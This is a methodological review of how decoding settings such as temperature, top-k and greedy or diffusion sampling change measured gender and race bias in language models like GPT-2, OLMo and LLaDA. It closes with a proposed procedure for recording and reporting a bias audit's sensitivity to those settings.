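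Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found that temperature (T) could change whether GPT-2's texts about women or men scored as more toxic. They used openings from BOLD, a collection of sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, and generated 20 completions for each. They scored the texts' toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and divided the average score for women by the average for men. For ten-token completions, texts about women scored as more toxic at T = 1, but texts about men scored as more toxic at T = 0.6.

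This result is weaker than it sounds because the ratio at T = 1 was only 1.07, so a small change was enough to push it below 1, and the paper gives no interval to show how much the ratio varies by chance. Completion length had a larger effect, raising the ratio at the default settings from 1.07 at ten tokens to 1.43 at fifty. Greedy decoding also produced unusually high ratios, so the ratio did not simply rise or fall with temperature. However, the greedy ratios are less reliable because they come from only one completion per opening.

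Akyürek and colleagues also tested GPT-3, with five completions per opening. They used two sets of openings and two classifiers, Detoxify and Google's Perspective. The second set consists of short templates, such as "The woman is the most".

| Toxicity for women divided by toxicity for men | Detoxify, T = 1 | Detoxify, T = 0.6 | Perspective, T = 1 | Perspective, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, 10 tokens | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
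| BOLD, 30 tokens | 1.62 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Templates, 10 tokens | 1.22 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Templates, 30 tokens | 1.31 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 1.36 |

Lowering the temperature increased the ratio in every comparison with the templates, but reduced it or left it about the same with BOLD. The choice of classifier had a larger effect, which a study that varies only the sampling settings can miss. On the BOLD openings, Detoxify rated the texts about women as far more toxic, while Perspective rated the texts about men as more toxic, and this was true at every temperature.

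### Does a higher temperature make text more hostile?

Dhamala and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced more negative text. Das and Balke found the opposite in a similar study published the same year. They used prompts about Black and white people, and the completions became less toxic and less negative in sentiment as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.9. Changing k had no consistent effect.

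| | Dhamala and colleagues | Das and Balke |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | gender, race, religion, sexual orientation | Black and white people |
| Openings | templates from Sheng and colleagues, Wikipedia sentences | templates from Sheng and colleagues |
| Models | GPT-2 small, GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-2 large, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, three versions of GPT-3 |
| Measures | regard, sentiment | toxicity, sentiment |
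| Length of completions | one sentence | 50 tokens |
| Temperatures | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Values of k | 10 to 2,000 | 10 to 110 |

The choice of groups, openings, model size or classifiers doesn't fully explain the conflict between the two studies. Dhamala and colleagues also tested openings about Black and white people, and both studies used the templates from the 2019 regard test and ran GPT-Neo 1.3B. The classifiers differ in part, since toxicity is not the same as regard, but both teams measured sentiment with the same program, VADER, and their sentiment results also conflict.

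The length of the completions may better explain the difference. At low temperatures GPT-2 tends to repeat itself, so a 50-token text can contain the same hostile phrase several times. VADER adds up ratings for individual words and converts the total to a score between −1 and 1. One word rated −2 gives a score of about −0.46, and the same word three times gives about −0.84. Das and Balke counted a text as negative from 0.5 on VADER's negative scale, while Dhamala and colleagues used −0.25 on the overall score. If the two scales are comparable, a single hostile word would be enough for Dhamala and colleagues to count a text as negative, but Das and Balke would count it only if the model repeated the word. Repetition becomes rarer as the temperature rises, so the share of negative texts could fall in one study and rise in the other. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though scoring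 only the first sentence of each 50-token text would be easy.

The effect of temperature may also depend on how common hostile texts are at a low temperature. In the simplified choice between two kinds of text, a higher temperature moves the share of hostile texts towards 50%. The share would rise if most texts were harmless at a low temperature, as in Dhamala and colleagues' results for men and women, but fall if the most likely continuation were hostile. Das and Balke observed something similar with beam search, which looks for the most probable text as a whole. When GPT-2 followed more than 20 candidates at once, its output was more toxic than under any of the sampling settings they tried, which they call a "bias likelihood trap". Sheng and colleagues had found beam search to be the least biased method on several measures, but they used shorter texts and did not measure toxicity.

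#### How strong is the evidence?

Many of the p-values in Das and Balke's tables are wrong, which weakens the evidence for their result. They calculated rank correlations between temperature and each score across eight temperatures. With eight points, a correlation of −0.38 has a p-value of about 0.35, but the table gives 0.035. A correlation of −0.62 should have a p-value of about 0.10 but is listed with 0.01. One correlation of −0.01, which is practically no relation, is listed with a p-value of 0.03.

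The correlations themselves imply that about two-thirds of the toxicity results and fewer than half of the sentiment results are statistically significant. The overall direction still looks credible, because 159 of the 168 correlations with temperature are negative. They are not independent, since they come from the same few models and openings, but so many negative correlations would be surprising if temperature made no difference.

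The finding that k has no effect is less secure. It rests on only six values of k, from 10 to 110. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so a moderate trend could easily have gone unnoticed. Six of the 48 correlations with k reach that level, four negative and two positive. The range also stops well short of 250, where Dhamala and colleagues saw two groups change places.

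Das and Balke report how toxic the texts about each group are, but they do not analyse how the difference between the groups changes. Toxicity could fall for both groups while the gap between them grows, shrinks or stays the same. Their result therefore conflicts with Dhamala and colleagues' finding about the level of hostile text, but not with the finding that the gap narrows.

Das and Balke show why comparing top-k and top-p at single settings is risky. At T = 0.9, GPT-2's output was more toxic under top-k with k = 70 than under top-p with p = 0.6, but with k = 50 it was less toxic than under the same top-p setting.

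### Who appears in stories about workers

Two 2026 studies of gender and occupation in newer models use the reversed test, in which the model invents a character for a given job.

In their comparison of OLMo 3's training stages, Gadhia and colleagues ran every version of the model at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. They generated 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. Higher temperatures made women less common. Each one-standard-deviation increase in temperature multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.81).

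The standard deviation of those four temperatures is about 0.29, so raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplies the odds of a female character by about 0.39. If women were 80% of the characters at T = 0.2, they would be about 61% at T = 1. The reverse change multiplies the odds by about 2.6, close to the roughly threefold increase from the extra training. Occupation has a far greater effect than either temperature or the extra training. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character are 8.2 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

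These figures describe only the overall share of women, so they can't show whether stereotypes became stronger or weaker. The statistical model applies a single temperature effect to every occupation, but according to the temperature formula, a lower temperature should make secretaries more often female and carpenters more often male. OLMo 3 makes women the majority in many of the occupations, so lowering the temperature would raise the overall share of women even if carpenters became more often male. Estimating a separate temperature effect for each occupation would show whether this happens.

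Some of the apparent decline in women at high temperatures could also come from labelling errors. Another language model labelled each character as a man or a woman. In stories where the prompt had specified the gender, its label matched 90.5% of the time. The paper doesn't report this rate by temperature, so we can't tell whether the model made more mistakes on the more varied text at high temperatures.

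In a second set of stories, where the prompt did specify the gender, a higher temperature lowered both sentiment and regard, although by less than the training stages did. This agrees with Dhamala and colleagues' results for GPT-2 and suggests that looser sampling still produces less favourable text in at least one model released several years later.

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, found a much smaller change in the share of women in the output of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They tested 60 occupations with three prompts each.

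| Setting, Qwen2.5-7B | Share of female protagonists |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 78.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 79.3% |
| T = 0.5, p = 0.9 | 80.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 81.7% |

The direction is the same as in OLMo 3, but the overall share of women varies by only three percentage points. Decoding could still affect gender strongly in this model, because an overall share can hide large changes in individual occupations. Suppose that women are the protagonists in 90% of the stories for 48 occupations and in 30% for the other 12. The overall share is then 78%. If greedy decoding always picks the more likely gender, every story about the first group has a female protagonist and every story about the second has a male one, but the overall share rises only to 80%.

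### Models that don't write from left to right

Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, in which the sampler has a much larger effect. GPT-2 writes one token after another and keeps each token it draws. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. At each step, the program draws a candidate token for every remaining blank, then uses a rule to decide which candidates to keep and which to discard.

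LLaDA, one of the two main models in the study, normally keeps the drawn words with the highest probabilities. This puts less likely words at a disadvantage even after the program has drawn them. Suppose a blank has a 60% chance of being "he" and a 40% chance of being "she". If the program draws "he", the word has a fairly high score and may well stay. If it draws "she", the lower score makes the program more likely to discard the word and draw again at the next step, when it could draw "he". In one step that the researchers recorded, the blank where the program had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28. It would have ranked third under a rule that ignored which word the program had drawn.

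The researchers estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of the more likely gender by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would lower the less likely gender's chance from 40% to 22%. For Dream, the other main model, they estimate a factor of about 50 under a similar rule, with a wide interval from 21 to 185. Dream's example code uses a different rule that does not have this effect.

The order in which the model fills the blanks has a separate effect. LLaDA tends to fill in the words it is most confident about first, and these lean towards a male character before any pronoun has appeared. To test this, the researchers stopped the model just before the first gendered word and then had it finish all the stories in the same random order. Among occupations for which the model had begun with no clear preference, men were the protagonists in 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence and 49% of those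 begun in random order. These models can also write faster by filling in several words at a time. For the same kind of occupation, the share of male protagonists rose from 55% when LLaDA filled in one word per step to 80% when it filled in four.

The two effects together can reverse the model's initial preference. Before writing anything, LLaDA gives a 66% probability that a manager in a story will be a woman, but only 21% of its finished stories have a female manager. The earlier words must have shifted the preference towards men first, because the rule that favours likely words would have increased the 66% on its own.

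#### A test of the temperature formula

These experiments also directly test how temperature affects the link between gender and occupation, which few studies do. Che and colleagues compared the log-odds of a female protagonist in the stories with the model's log-odds before it started writing, and summarised the relationship as a slope. A slope of 1 means the stories reproduce the model's initial preferences, a larger slope means they exaggerate them, and a smaller one means they weaken them.

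| Temperature | Slope, LLaDA's usual rule | Slope, rule that ignores the word drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

If the formula for single tokens applied exactly to whole stories, the slope would be proportional to 1/T. Under the rule that ignores the word drawn, the slope is proportional to 1/T^0.8, which is fairly close. Under LLaDA's usual rule, temperature affects the slope much less, and the stories exaggerate the model's preferences at every temperature tested.

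A high temperature weakens the stereotypes but also makes the text less fluent. At T = 1, under the rule that ignores the word drawn, the average fluency rating was 1.72 out of 5, and 87% of the stories, which were meant to be in English, contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. A setting can therefore reduce measured bias simply by degrading the text.

GPT-2 has neither of the extra effects found in diffusion models, so the large changes in LLaDA don't indicate how much GPT-2's job lists should change. But a test of a newer model that reports only k and T may omit the most influential setting.

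### Small changes in average scores

Not every study finds that sampling settings have a large effect on measured bias. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, on more than 2,400 pairs of sentences. Each pair contains a stereotype found in Nepal and a statement that counters it, such as the claim that Tharu men are suited to farming rather than study and the reply that many excel academically.

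One measure records whether a model agrees more with the stereotype than with the counterstatement. Its average ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across the sampling settings, and increasing p raised it. The other measure records how often a model completes an unfinished sentence with a stereotype. It varied by only 1.5 percentage points, from 0.740 to 0.755, so the shape of its relationship with temperature hardly matters. The paper describes that relationship as U-shaped but reports a peak at T = 0.3, which is the opposite shape.

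The same models therefore seem fairly sensitive to the settings when asked whether they agree with a stereotype, but almost insensitive when asked to finish a sentence. However, Pandey and Chhetri report averages over seven models, which can stay the same if a setting raises one model's score and lowers another's.

*SPAGBias*, the study of men, women and places, raises a different problem because it counts how many results are statistically significant. The researchers asked six models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, such as a kitchen or a garage, and repeated each question 30 times at T = 1. Microsoft's Phi-3 showed a statistically significant preference for one gender in all 62 places, and a DeepSeek model did so in 32.

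With 30 answers, one gender has to come up at least 21 times for the preference to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose a model at T = 1 answers "women" 55% of the time for a certain place. It would give that answer 16 or 17 times on average, and the result would usually not be significant. At T = 0.1, the formula raises the probability to 88%, or about 26 answers out of 30. The place would then almost always count as biased, although the model's underlying preference had not changed. Temperature affects the number of significant results most in a model with many mild preferences. The DeepSeek model may be an example, since it had by far the fewest significant results at T = 1.

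### How much of this applies to GPT-2's job lists?

The most consistent result across these studies is that a higher temperature weakens a model's preference between two outcomes, as the formula predicts. This effect explains the smaller gap in regard between men and women in GPT-2 and the slopes in LLaDA, and it fits the lower share of women in OLMo 3 and Qwen. The odds of one job over another, such as nurse over mechanic, would therefore probably differ more between men and women at T = 0.7 than they did in the 2021 audit.

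The spread of jobs is harder to predict. None of these studies measures how many different jobs a model gives men and women, or what share goes to the most common ones. Sheng and colleagues' vocabulary counts show that looser sampling makes GPT-2's text more varied, but they don't compare the variety between men and women. A flatter distribution can lengthen the lists of jobs for both men and women without making the two lists more alike.

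The effect of top-k has no reliable direction. Dhamala and colleagues found that a larger k generally reduced the differences between groups but could also change the order of the groups. Das and Balke tested smaller values of k and found no consistent trend in the amount of hostile text. Neither team tested whether a larger k makes men's and women's jobs more alike. The few usable rows in Kirk and colleagues' appendix remain the most direct evidence on that question.

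## Which settings show the model's own tendencies?

Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off shows GPT-2's own job probabilities, because the program then draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. The 2021 audit by Kirk and colleagues came close, but it sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. They chose those settings because users were likely to have the same ones. An auditor can also calculate the probabilities without sampling, but they still describe only how GPT-2 continues one particular sentence.

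### Probabilities, best guesses and what users see

An audit could measure the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to jobs, its single most probable answer, or the text its users see. Suppose that after "The woman works as a", "nurse" has a probability of 12% and "waitress" 11%. The two jobs would look almost equally likely in an audit of the probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, would return "nurse" every time. At T = 0.5, a user would see about six nurses for every five waitresses.

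Greedy decoding suits an audit of software that takes one answer from the model, such as a program that fills in a form. It can't measure the spread of jobs for a prompt, because it returns only one. It also picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable job title, as the example with "sales" showed.

The 2021 settings are closest to the model's probabilities, apart from the cut-off at k = 50. Generating more completions doesn't correct for the cut-off, because a job title it excludes won't appear in any sample, however large.

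What users see depends on their sampling settings, so anyone auditing it needs to know which settings they use. Kirk and colleagues used download figures to show that the small GPT-2 was popular, but those figures don't include users' settings.

### The case for default settings

Kirk and colleagues set out to study the model as non-experts use it, without carefully tuned settings. The cut-off at 50 tokens suits that purpose because users who keep the defaults get the same cut-off. Fixed defaults also prevent auditors from trying many settings and reporting the one with the most striking gap.

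They counted jobs in completions for a similar reason. People ordinarily use GPT-2 to produce completions, whereas the results of word-list tests can depend heavily on which words the researchers choose.

The argument assumes that non-experts leave the settings alone, and the paper has no data on this. Hugging Face's tutorial encourages users to change them. It recommends sampling for most purposes, with temperatures above 0.8 for creative tasks and below 0.4 for tasks that require "thinking". The argument also wrongly assumes that GPT-2 has one set of defaults.

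### Whose defaults?

GPT-2's default sampling settings come from the software that runs it. OpenAI's original code used T = 1 and no truncation by default, so it sampled from the model's exact probabilities. The k = 40 that Kirk and colleagues mention in their appendix was an option OpenAI used for some of its sample texts.

The k of 50 is the default in Hugging Face's library. According to the documentation for version 5, the library uses a temperature of 1.0 and a k of 50 when a model's settings file doesn't specify them. The documentation for the previous version gives the same defaults. Hugging Face's settings file for GPT-2, *generation_config.json*, contains neither a temperature nor a k, so the defaults apply.

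Default settings differ between models. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025), a help page from a model-hosting company, lists T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Even if Llama and GPT-2 had identical job probabilities, an audit at each model's defaults would usually find a stronger association between gender and job in Llama, because of its lower temperature.

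Sampling is off unless the user turns it on or the model's files enable it. Hugging Face's page on GPT-2 for version 5.17 of the library gives two Python examples that generate text, and neither sets a sampling option. One uses the pipeline, a ready-made function that takes a prompt and returns text. The other calls "generate", the more basic function behind the pipeline, which decodes greedily and so returns the same text every time. Someone who ran the job test with the second example would get one job for men and one for women, however many completions they collected.

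The pipeline does sample, because another of GPT-2's settings files, config.json, switches sampling on for text generation there. The change appears in Hugging Face's *Update config.json*, and the *config.json Commit History* shows that the file was last edited in May 2020, nine months before Kirk and colleagues posted their audit. Kirk and colleagues must have used the pipeline or switched sampling on themselves.

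The default temperature now depends on the function too. In recent versions of the library, the pipeline uses T = 0.7 unless the user or the model's files set another value, and GPT-2's files don't. A researcher who repeats the 2021 audit through the pipeline with default settings would therefore sample at T = 0.7 instead of T = 1. Hugging Face's main page for GPT-2 also provides ready-made commands for querying the model on a server at T = 0.5.

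The last column of the table uses the invented odds ratio of 16 for nurse against manager, assuming that both jobs survive any truncation.

| Way of running GPT-2 | Temperature | Truncation | Odds ratio in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original code | 1 | none | 16 |
| "Generate", no settings changed | greedy | top token only | none, one job per prompt |
| "Generate", sampling switched on | 1 | k = 50 | 16 |
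| Pipeline, recent versions | 0.7 | k = 50 | about 53 |
| Server commands on the model's page | 0.5 | depends on the server | 256 |

Every row uses the same model, with either default settings or settings from a ready-made example. Using defaults is still a reasonable way to test what users see, but that reasoning supports testing several of these rows.

### Calculating the probability of a job

An auditor can calculate the model's probability for a job title by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (the chain rule), as in the earlier example with "security guard".

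If GPT-2 gives "security" a probability of 6% after "The man works as a", and then gives "guard" a probability of 85%, the probability of "security guard" is 0.06 × 0.85, or 5.1%. If the figures after "The woman works as a" are 1.5% and 80%, the probability is 1.2%. "Security guard" is then 4.25 times as likely after the prompt about a man. This ratio has no sampling error because it is calculated directly from the model's probabilities.

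The calculation also takes little compute. One run of GPT-2 on the prompt gives the probability of every possible first token. A title with more than one token needs another run for its second token, but titles with the same first token, such as "security guard" and "security officer", can share that run. Two hundred two-token titles with different first tokens need 201 runs per prompt, while sampling 7,000 completions of several tokens each takes tens of thousands of runs.

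Two mistakes can easily distort a measurement of GPT-2's word probabilities. The first is leaving out the space before a word, which GPT-2 treats as part of the token. In Hugging Face's example, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. A program that scores "nurse" without the space would look up the wrong token and find almost no probability. The second is using scores from after the sampling settings have acted on them. In Hugging Face's library, "output_logits" gives the model's unprocessed scores, while "output_scores" gives the processed ones.

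#### What the cut-off does to the same title

The calculation can show how probabilities under the 2021 settings differ from the model's own. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the 50 most likely first tokens hold 65% of the probability for men and 80% for women, and that the 50 most likely tokens after "security" hold 98% for both. Dividing by these totals raises the probability of "security guard" to 8.0% for men and 1.5% for women. This makes the title 5.2 times as likely for men as for women, up from 4.25 times, with no change to the model.

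Kirk and colleagues report shares of recognised titles instead of shares of completions, which removes most of this distortion. The first division affects every title after the same prompt equally, so it cancels when one title is compared with the total. Top-k still increases the shares of the titles it keeps by excluding others. This effect is probably small for common jobs such as waitress, but its exact size is unknown because the paper doesn't report how much probability the 50 tokens held. Running the model once on each prompt would be enough to measure that probability for the first token.

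#### Which jobs does the calculation miss?

Sampling can turn up jobs that nobody thought to look for, such as "monk" for Buddhist men. The calculation covers only titles on a list the auditor has written, so the choice of titles can affect the result. Kirk and colleagues had a similar concern about other tests based on word lists. An official list of occupations would leave out "prostitute", one of the most one-sided titles in their results. A list taken from GPT-2's completions would leave out any titles the sampling settings had excluded. Combining the two lists would reduce the problem.

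"Janitor", "cleaner" and "custodian" can describe the same job, so the auditor also has to add up their probabilities to compare that job between men and women. This works for titles that begin with different words. Adding the probabilities of "nurse" and "nurse practitioner" counts "nurse practitioner" twice, because the probability of the token "nurse" already includes every title that starts with it.

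Even a long list of job titles will not cover every completion, because some don't contain a job and others name one later, as in "a very good nurse". The total probability of the listed titles shows how much the calculation covers. Suppose the listed titles cover 70% of the total probability for women and 50% for men, and the five most common titles make up 29% and 12% of that total. As shares of the listed titles, the top five make up 41% for women and 24% for men, the same as in the 2021 audit. If all the uncovered probability belonged to other jobs, the shares would be 29% and 12%. The gap is 17 points in both cases. But if the uncovered probability belonged to other jobs for women and to no jobs for men, the gap would be 5 points, and in the reverse case it would be 29.

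Sampling at T = 1 without truncation can show what the uncovered part contains. The usual reason for truncation is weaker here because an occasional strange token does less damage in a ten-word completion than in a long text. Calculation is still better for comparing known jobs, especially rare ones, but sampling can find jobs an auditor has overlooked.

### A model's "belief" and its sampler

In their 2026 study of diffusion language models, Che and colleagues similarly separate the model's "belief" about a character's gender from the amplification that the sampler adds. To calculate this "belief", which is a probability, they run the model once on a page of blanks, find the position in the first part of the story most likely to hold a gendered word such as "she" or "his", and compare the probabilities of the female and male words there.

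They checked this figure against 120 stories for each of 60 occupations, sampled in ways that should follow the model's probabilities exactly. The rank correlation between the calculated and observed shares of women was 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. The calculation took one run of the model per occupation, while sampling took 11,520 (96 steps for each of the 120 stories).

The model's own tendencies are easier to separate from the effects of sampling settings in models like GPT-2, which write from left to right. As Che and colleagues point out, sampling at T = 1 without truncation follows the model's probabilities, so only temperature and truncation can distort them. But running GPT-2 once on a prompt gives probabilities only for the next token. These are enough for most of the job test, because the job usually comes straight after the prompt, but not for predicting the gender of a character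 who first appears as "she" in the third sentence of a story.

The stereotypes remain without the effect of the sampler. The calculated probabilities for LLaDA and Dream already had rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.76 with the real share of women in each occupation.

The researchers also calculated a second version of the belief from the expected number of female and male pronouns in the whole story. It can differ from the first if stories about one gender use more pronouns. The job test also requires a choice about what to measure. The chain rule gives the probability that a title comes directly after the prompt, while Kirk and colleagues counted every title in the completion, including "maid" in "a waitress and a maid". Both are legitimate measures of GPT-2's tendencies, but they can give different numbers at the same settings.

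### A different sentence gives a different answer

The wording of the prompt also affects the result, and no sampling setting can correct for that. Kirk and colleagues used a single sentence pattern to limit the variation in the jobs returned. This keeps the comparison between men and women consistent, but the results cover only prompts with "works as a". Sheng and colleagues had also used "had a job as".

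Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) found in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* that the measured link between gender and occupation in GPT-2 depends strongly on the wording of the prompt. They worked in the opposite direction, giving the model an occupation and reading the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They did not sample, so temperature and top-k had no effect. The table shows results for six of their 17 sentence patterns, averaged over many occupations.

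| Opening | "He" minus "she", percentage points | "He" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|
| The [job] wanted that | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| The [job] desired that | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| The [job] yelled that | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| The [job] yelled because | 13.6 | 2.2 |
| The [job] cried because | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| The [job] drove because | 26.6 | 4.0 |

Across all 17 patterns, the largest difference in probability is 44 times the smallest, but the largest ratio is only 2.6 times the smallest. Much of the variation in the difference therefore comes from how likely GPT-2 is to use any pronoun at that point. For example, "desired" gives a larger difference than "wanted", but the ratios for the two verbs are fairly similar, and a pronoun of either gender is several times as likely after "desired that". Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that the difference is larger because "desired" is a more powerful and masculine word,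 but the similar ratios don't support this as the main explanation. In every pattern, "he" is on average at least 1.5 times as likely as "she".

Most of the gap also has little to do with the occupation. In the small GPT-2, the average gap between "he" and "she" was 16.4 percentage points with an occupation in the sentence and 12.6 points when the researchers replaced the occupation with "person". The 2021 audit is less exposed to this problem because a job that GPT-2 tends to return for anyone would appear on the lists for both men and women, and so would not create a gap between them.

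Instead of short patterns, Alnegheimish and colleagues used sentences about occupations adapted from Wikipedia, such as "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". With these, the average gap in the small GPT-2 was only 6.0 points. But the adapted sentences differ from the short patterns in their last word as well as in length and realism. They end in "where" if the grammar allows it, while the short patterns end in "that" or "because", and the last word clearly affects the measured gap. The researchers caution against calling either kind of test more accurate.

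Given only the marker that begins a text, all four versions of GPT-2 tested were more likely to start with "he", "his" or "him" than with the female equivalents. This measures how texts tend to begin and doesn't involve jobs, so leaving out the sentence doesn't avoid the problem. A tendency to connect women with nursing can only appear in a sentence that mentions women or nursing, so the closest thing to a general tendency would be a result that holds across many such sentences. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether their 17-point gap in the top-five share would hold with a different verb.

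### Associations that stay inside the model

A model can also associate gender with ability internally without visibly changing its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3 8B. They asked the models questions about 20 occupations, followed by a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They then examined the activations, which are the numbers a model calculates between reading a prompt and producing an answer.

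To find a pattern linked to expertise, they wrote one set of sentences in the voice of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in the voice of a beginner ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert one. Adding the resulting pattern to the activations while the model wrote an answer made the language more complex, so the pattern influences the output. They then measured how strongly the pattern appeared for different users. They report that its strength varied with the user's gender and race, while the reading level of the answers hardly changed.

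A hiring test gave a similar result. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that suggested different genders and races, and asked whether to hire each candidate. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet strengthening the expertise pattern in the smaller Gemma model raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and weakening it lowered the rate to 24.8%. If the pattern differs between groups, a change in the prompt or further training could make the hiring decisions differ too, although Fuentes and Mueller did not show this.

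The evidence is weaker for gender than their general conclusion suggests. They report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption to the main chart, which covers both the internal scores and the reading levels. Not all the differences they describe follow familiar stereotypes. For example, the larger Gemma model had high expertise scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide a difference in the output probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% for one candidate and 90% for another would answer "yes" for both. Comparing these probabilities is easier than examining activations, so it makes sense to do that first.

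Unlike models that were trained further to behave well, GPT-2 plainly shows its associations between gender and jobs in its completions. Internal measurements would be more useful for the 2021 prompts with first names, where the lists of jobs for men and women were much more alike. GPT-2 may connect those names only weakly with gender, or it may connect them strongly without much effect on the jobs it generates. We can't tell which from the completions alone.

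## How should an audit report its sensitivity to settings?

An audit should report the gap between men and women at several settings that people use, with an interval for each. The auditor should choose those settings before seeing any results. Recent guidance emphasizes recording settings more than varying them. For the GPT-2 job test, doing both would take a few hours on one graphics card.

### Existing guidance

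Akyürek and colleagues recommend presenting the results in a table where each row is a combination of prompts and sampling settings, and each column is a measure as scored by one tool. Their example for GPT-3 shows clearly that two sentiment tools give different results for the same texts. For ten-token completions of the Wikipedia openings at T = 1, VADER scored the texts about women 1.25 times as high as those about men, while the other tool gave a ratio of 0.98.

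Their example leaves out k and p, and its human ratings column is empty. It gives ratios without intervals, and readers can't tell from a ratio whether a change came from the texts about women or the texts about men.

Dhamala and colleagues ask researchers to document how they sampled, because some fairness studies had left this out. When they changed only k in their tests of GPT-2, the share of texts with negative regard ranged from 17.6% to 31.8% for straight people and from 16.5% to 36.8% for Asian people. Someone comparing two studies without knowing k could easily mistake such a difference for one between models.

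Das and Balke go further and call for testing the whole range of settings, although they ran out of time to do so themselves. They tested only 58 of the 112 ways to combine one of their eight temperatures with one of their eight values of p or six values of k.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, published more general guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should document and justify their choice of temperature, k and p. They should also log the model version, the provider that runs the model, the exact version of the code, the prompts and the scoring rules, and keep the full inputs and outputs. They should report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

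This guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do, such as answering science questions. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include the job test. Its advice on recording settings applies equally to both kinds of test, but its advice on choosing them does not. An evaluator measuring the best a model can do may reasonably adjust the temperature until the score peaks, but a bias auditor who did this would be choosing how much bias to report.

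The guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft, describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary.

### A procedure for the GPT-2 test

The auditor should first decide what to measure, then choose the main setting to match. This is T = 1 without truncation for the model's own job probabilities, greedy decoding for its single most likely job, or a particular group of users' settings for the jobs they see. The auditor should also choose the measures at this point. The top-five share works well for spread. For content, the auditor can list about ten jobs in advance, such as nurse and mechanic, and compare how often each one follows the two prompts.

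The next step is to list everything someone else would need to repeat the test. The table compares this list with what Kirk and colleagues state in their methods and settings appendix.

| What to record | In the 2021 audit |
|---|---|
| Model and version of its files | small GPT-2, version not stated |
| Software library and version | version not stated |
| Sampling on or off | not stated, but the varied completions show it was on |
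| T, k and p | T = 1, k = 50, p not stated |
| Length limit | 10 words |
| Random seeds | not stated |
| Completions per prompt | 7,000 for the basic pair, 1,000 per setting in the appendix |
| Title loss | 10.6% across prompts that mention a man or a woman, not stated for each setting |

The library version matters because the pipeline's default temperature has changed since 2021, while GPT-2 has stayed the same. A random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, so a second run on the same system should return the same text. A different graphics card or library version may still produce different text from the same seed, so the auditor should save the completions too.

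#### Settings and sample size

Four temperatures (0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.2) and three cut-offs (k = 10, k = 50 and none) give a grid of 12 settings. The grid includes the settings of the 2021 audit, the pipeline's current default of T = 0.7 with k = 50, and T = 1 without truncation as a reference. Greedy decoding is a thirteenth setting and needs only one completion per prompt. If the software under audit uses another setting, such as p = 0.9, the auditor adds it.

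An audit should test every temperature with every cut-off, because a lower temperature and a smaller k can move the gap in opposite directions. In Hugging Face's library, the auditor has to set k to 0 to switch top-k off, because if k is left out, the library uses its default of 50.

At each of the 12 sampling settings, the program generates completions until each prompt has 1,000 recognised titles. If 10.6% of completions contain no title and the rest name one each, this takes about 1,120 completions per prompt. If 40% contain no title, it takes about 1,670.

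The International Network advises evaluators to run a small trial first and check automated scoring against human judgement. For the job test, someone could read 100 completions per prompt at each setting, not just the default, and note any jobs the software missed. It may miss more jobs at higher temperatures because the text is less coherent.

#### Reporting the gap

For each setting, the report should give the figure for women, the figure for men, the gap between them and an interval for the gap. If it claims that the gap is sensitive to a setting, it should also give an interval for the change in the gap. With 1,000 titles per prompt and top-five shares like those in the 2021 audit, the interval is about 4 percentage points either way for one gap and about 6 points either way for the change between two settings, so a fall in the gap from 17 points to 13 could be chance. With 7,000 titles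 per prompt, the interval for the change narrows to about 2 points either way.

The auditor can report that the gap changes sign if its interval is entirely above zero at one setting and entirely below zero at another. If there were no real gap at any of the 12 settings, an auditor using this rule would wrongly report a sign change about 6% of the time.

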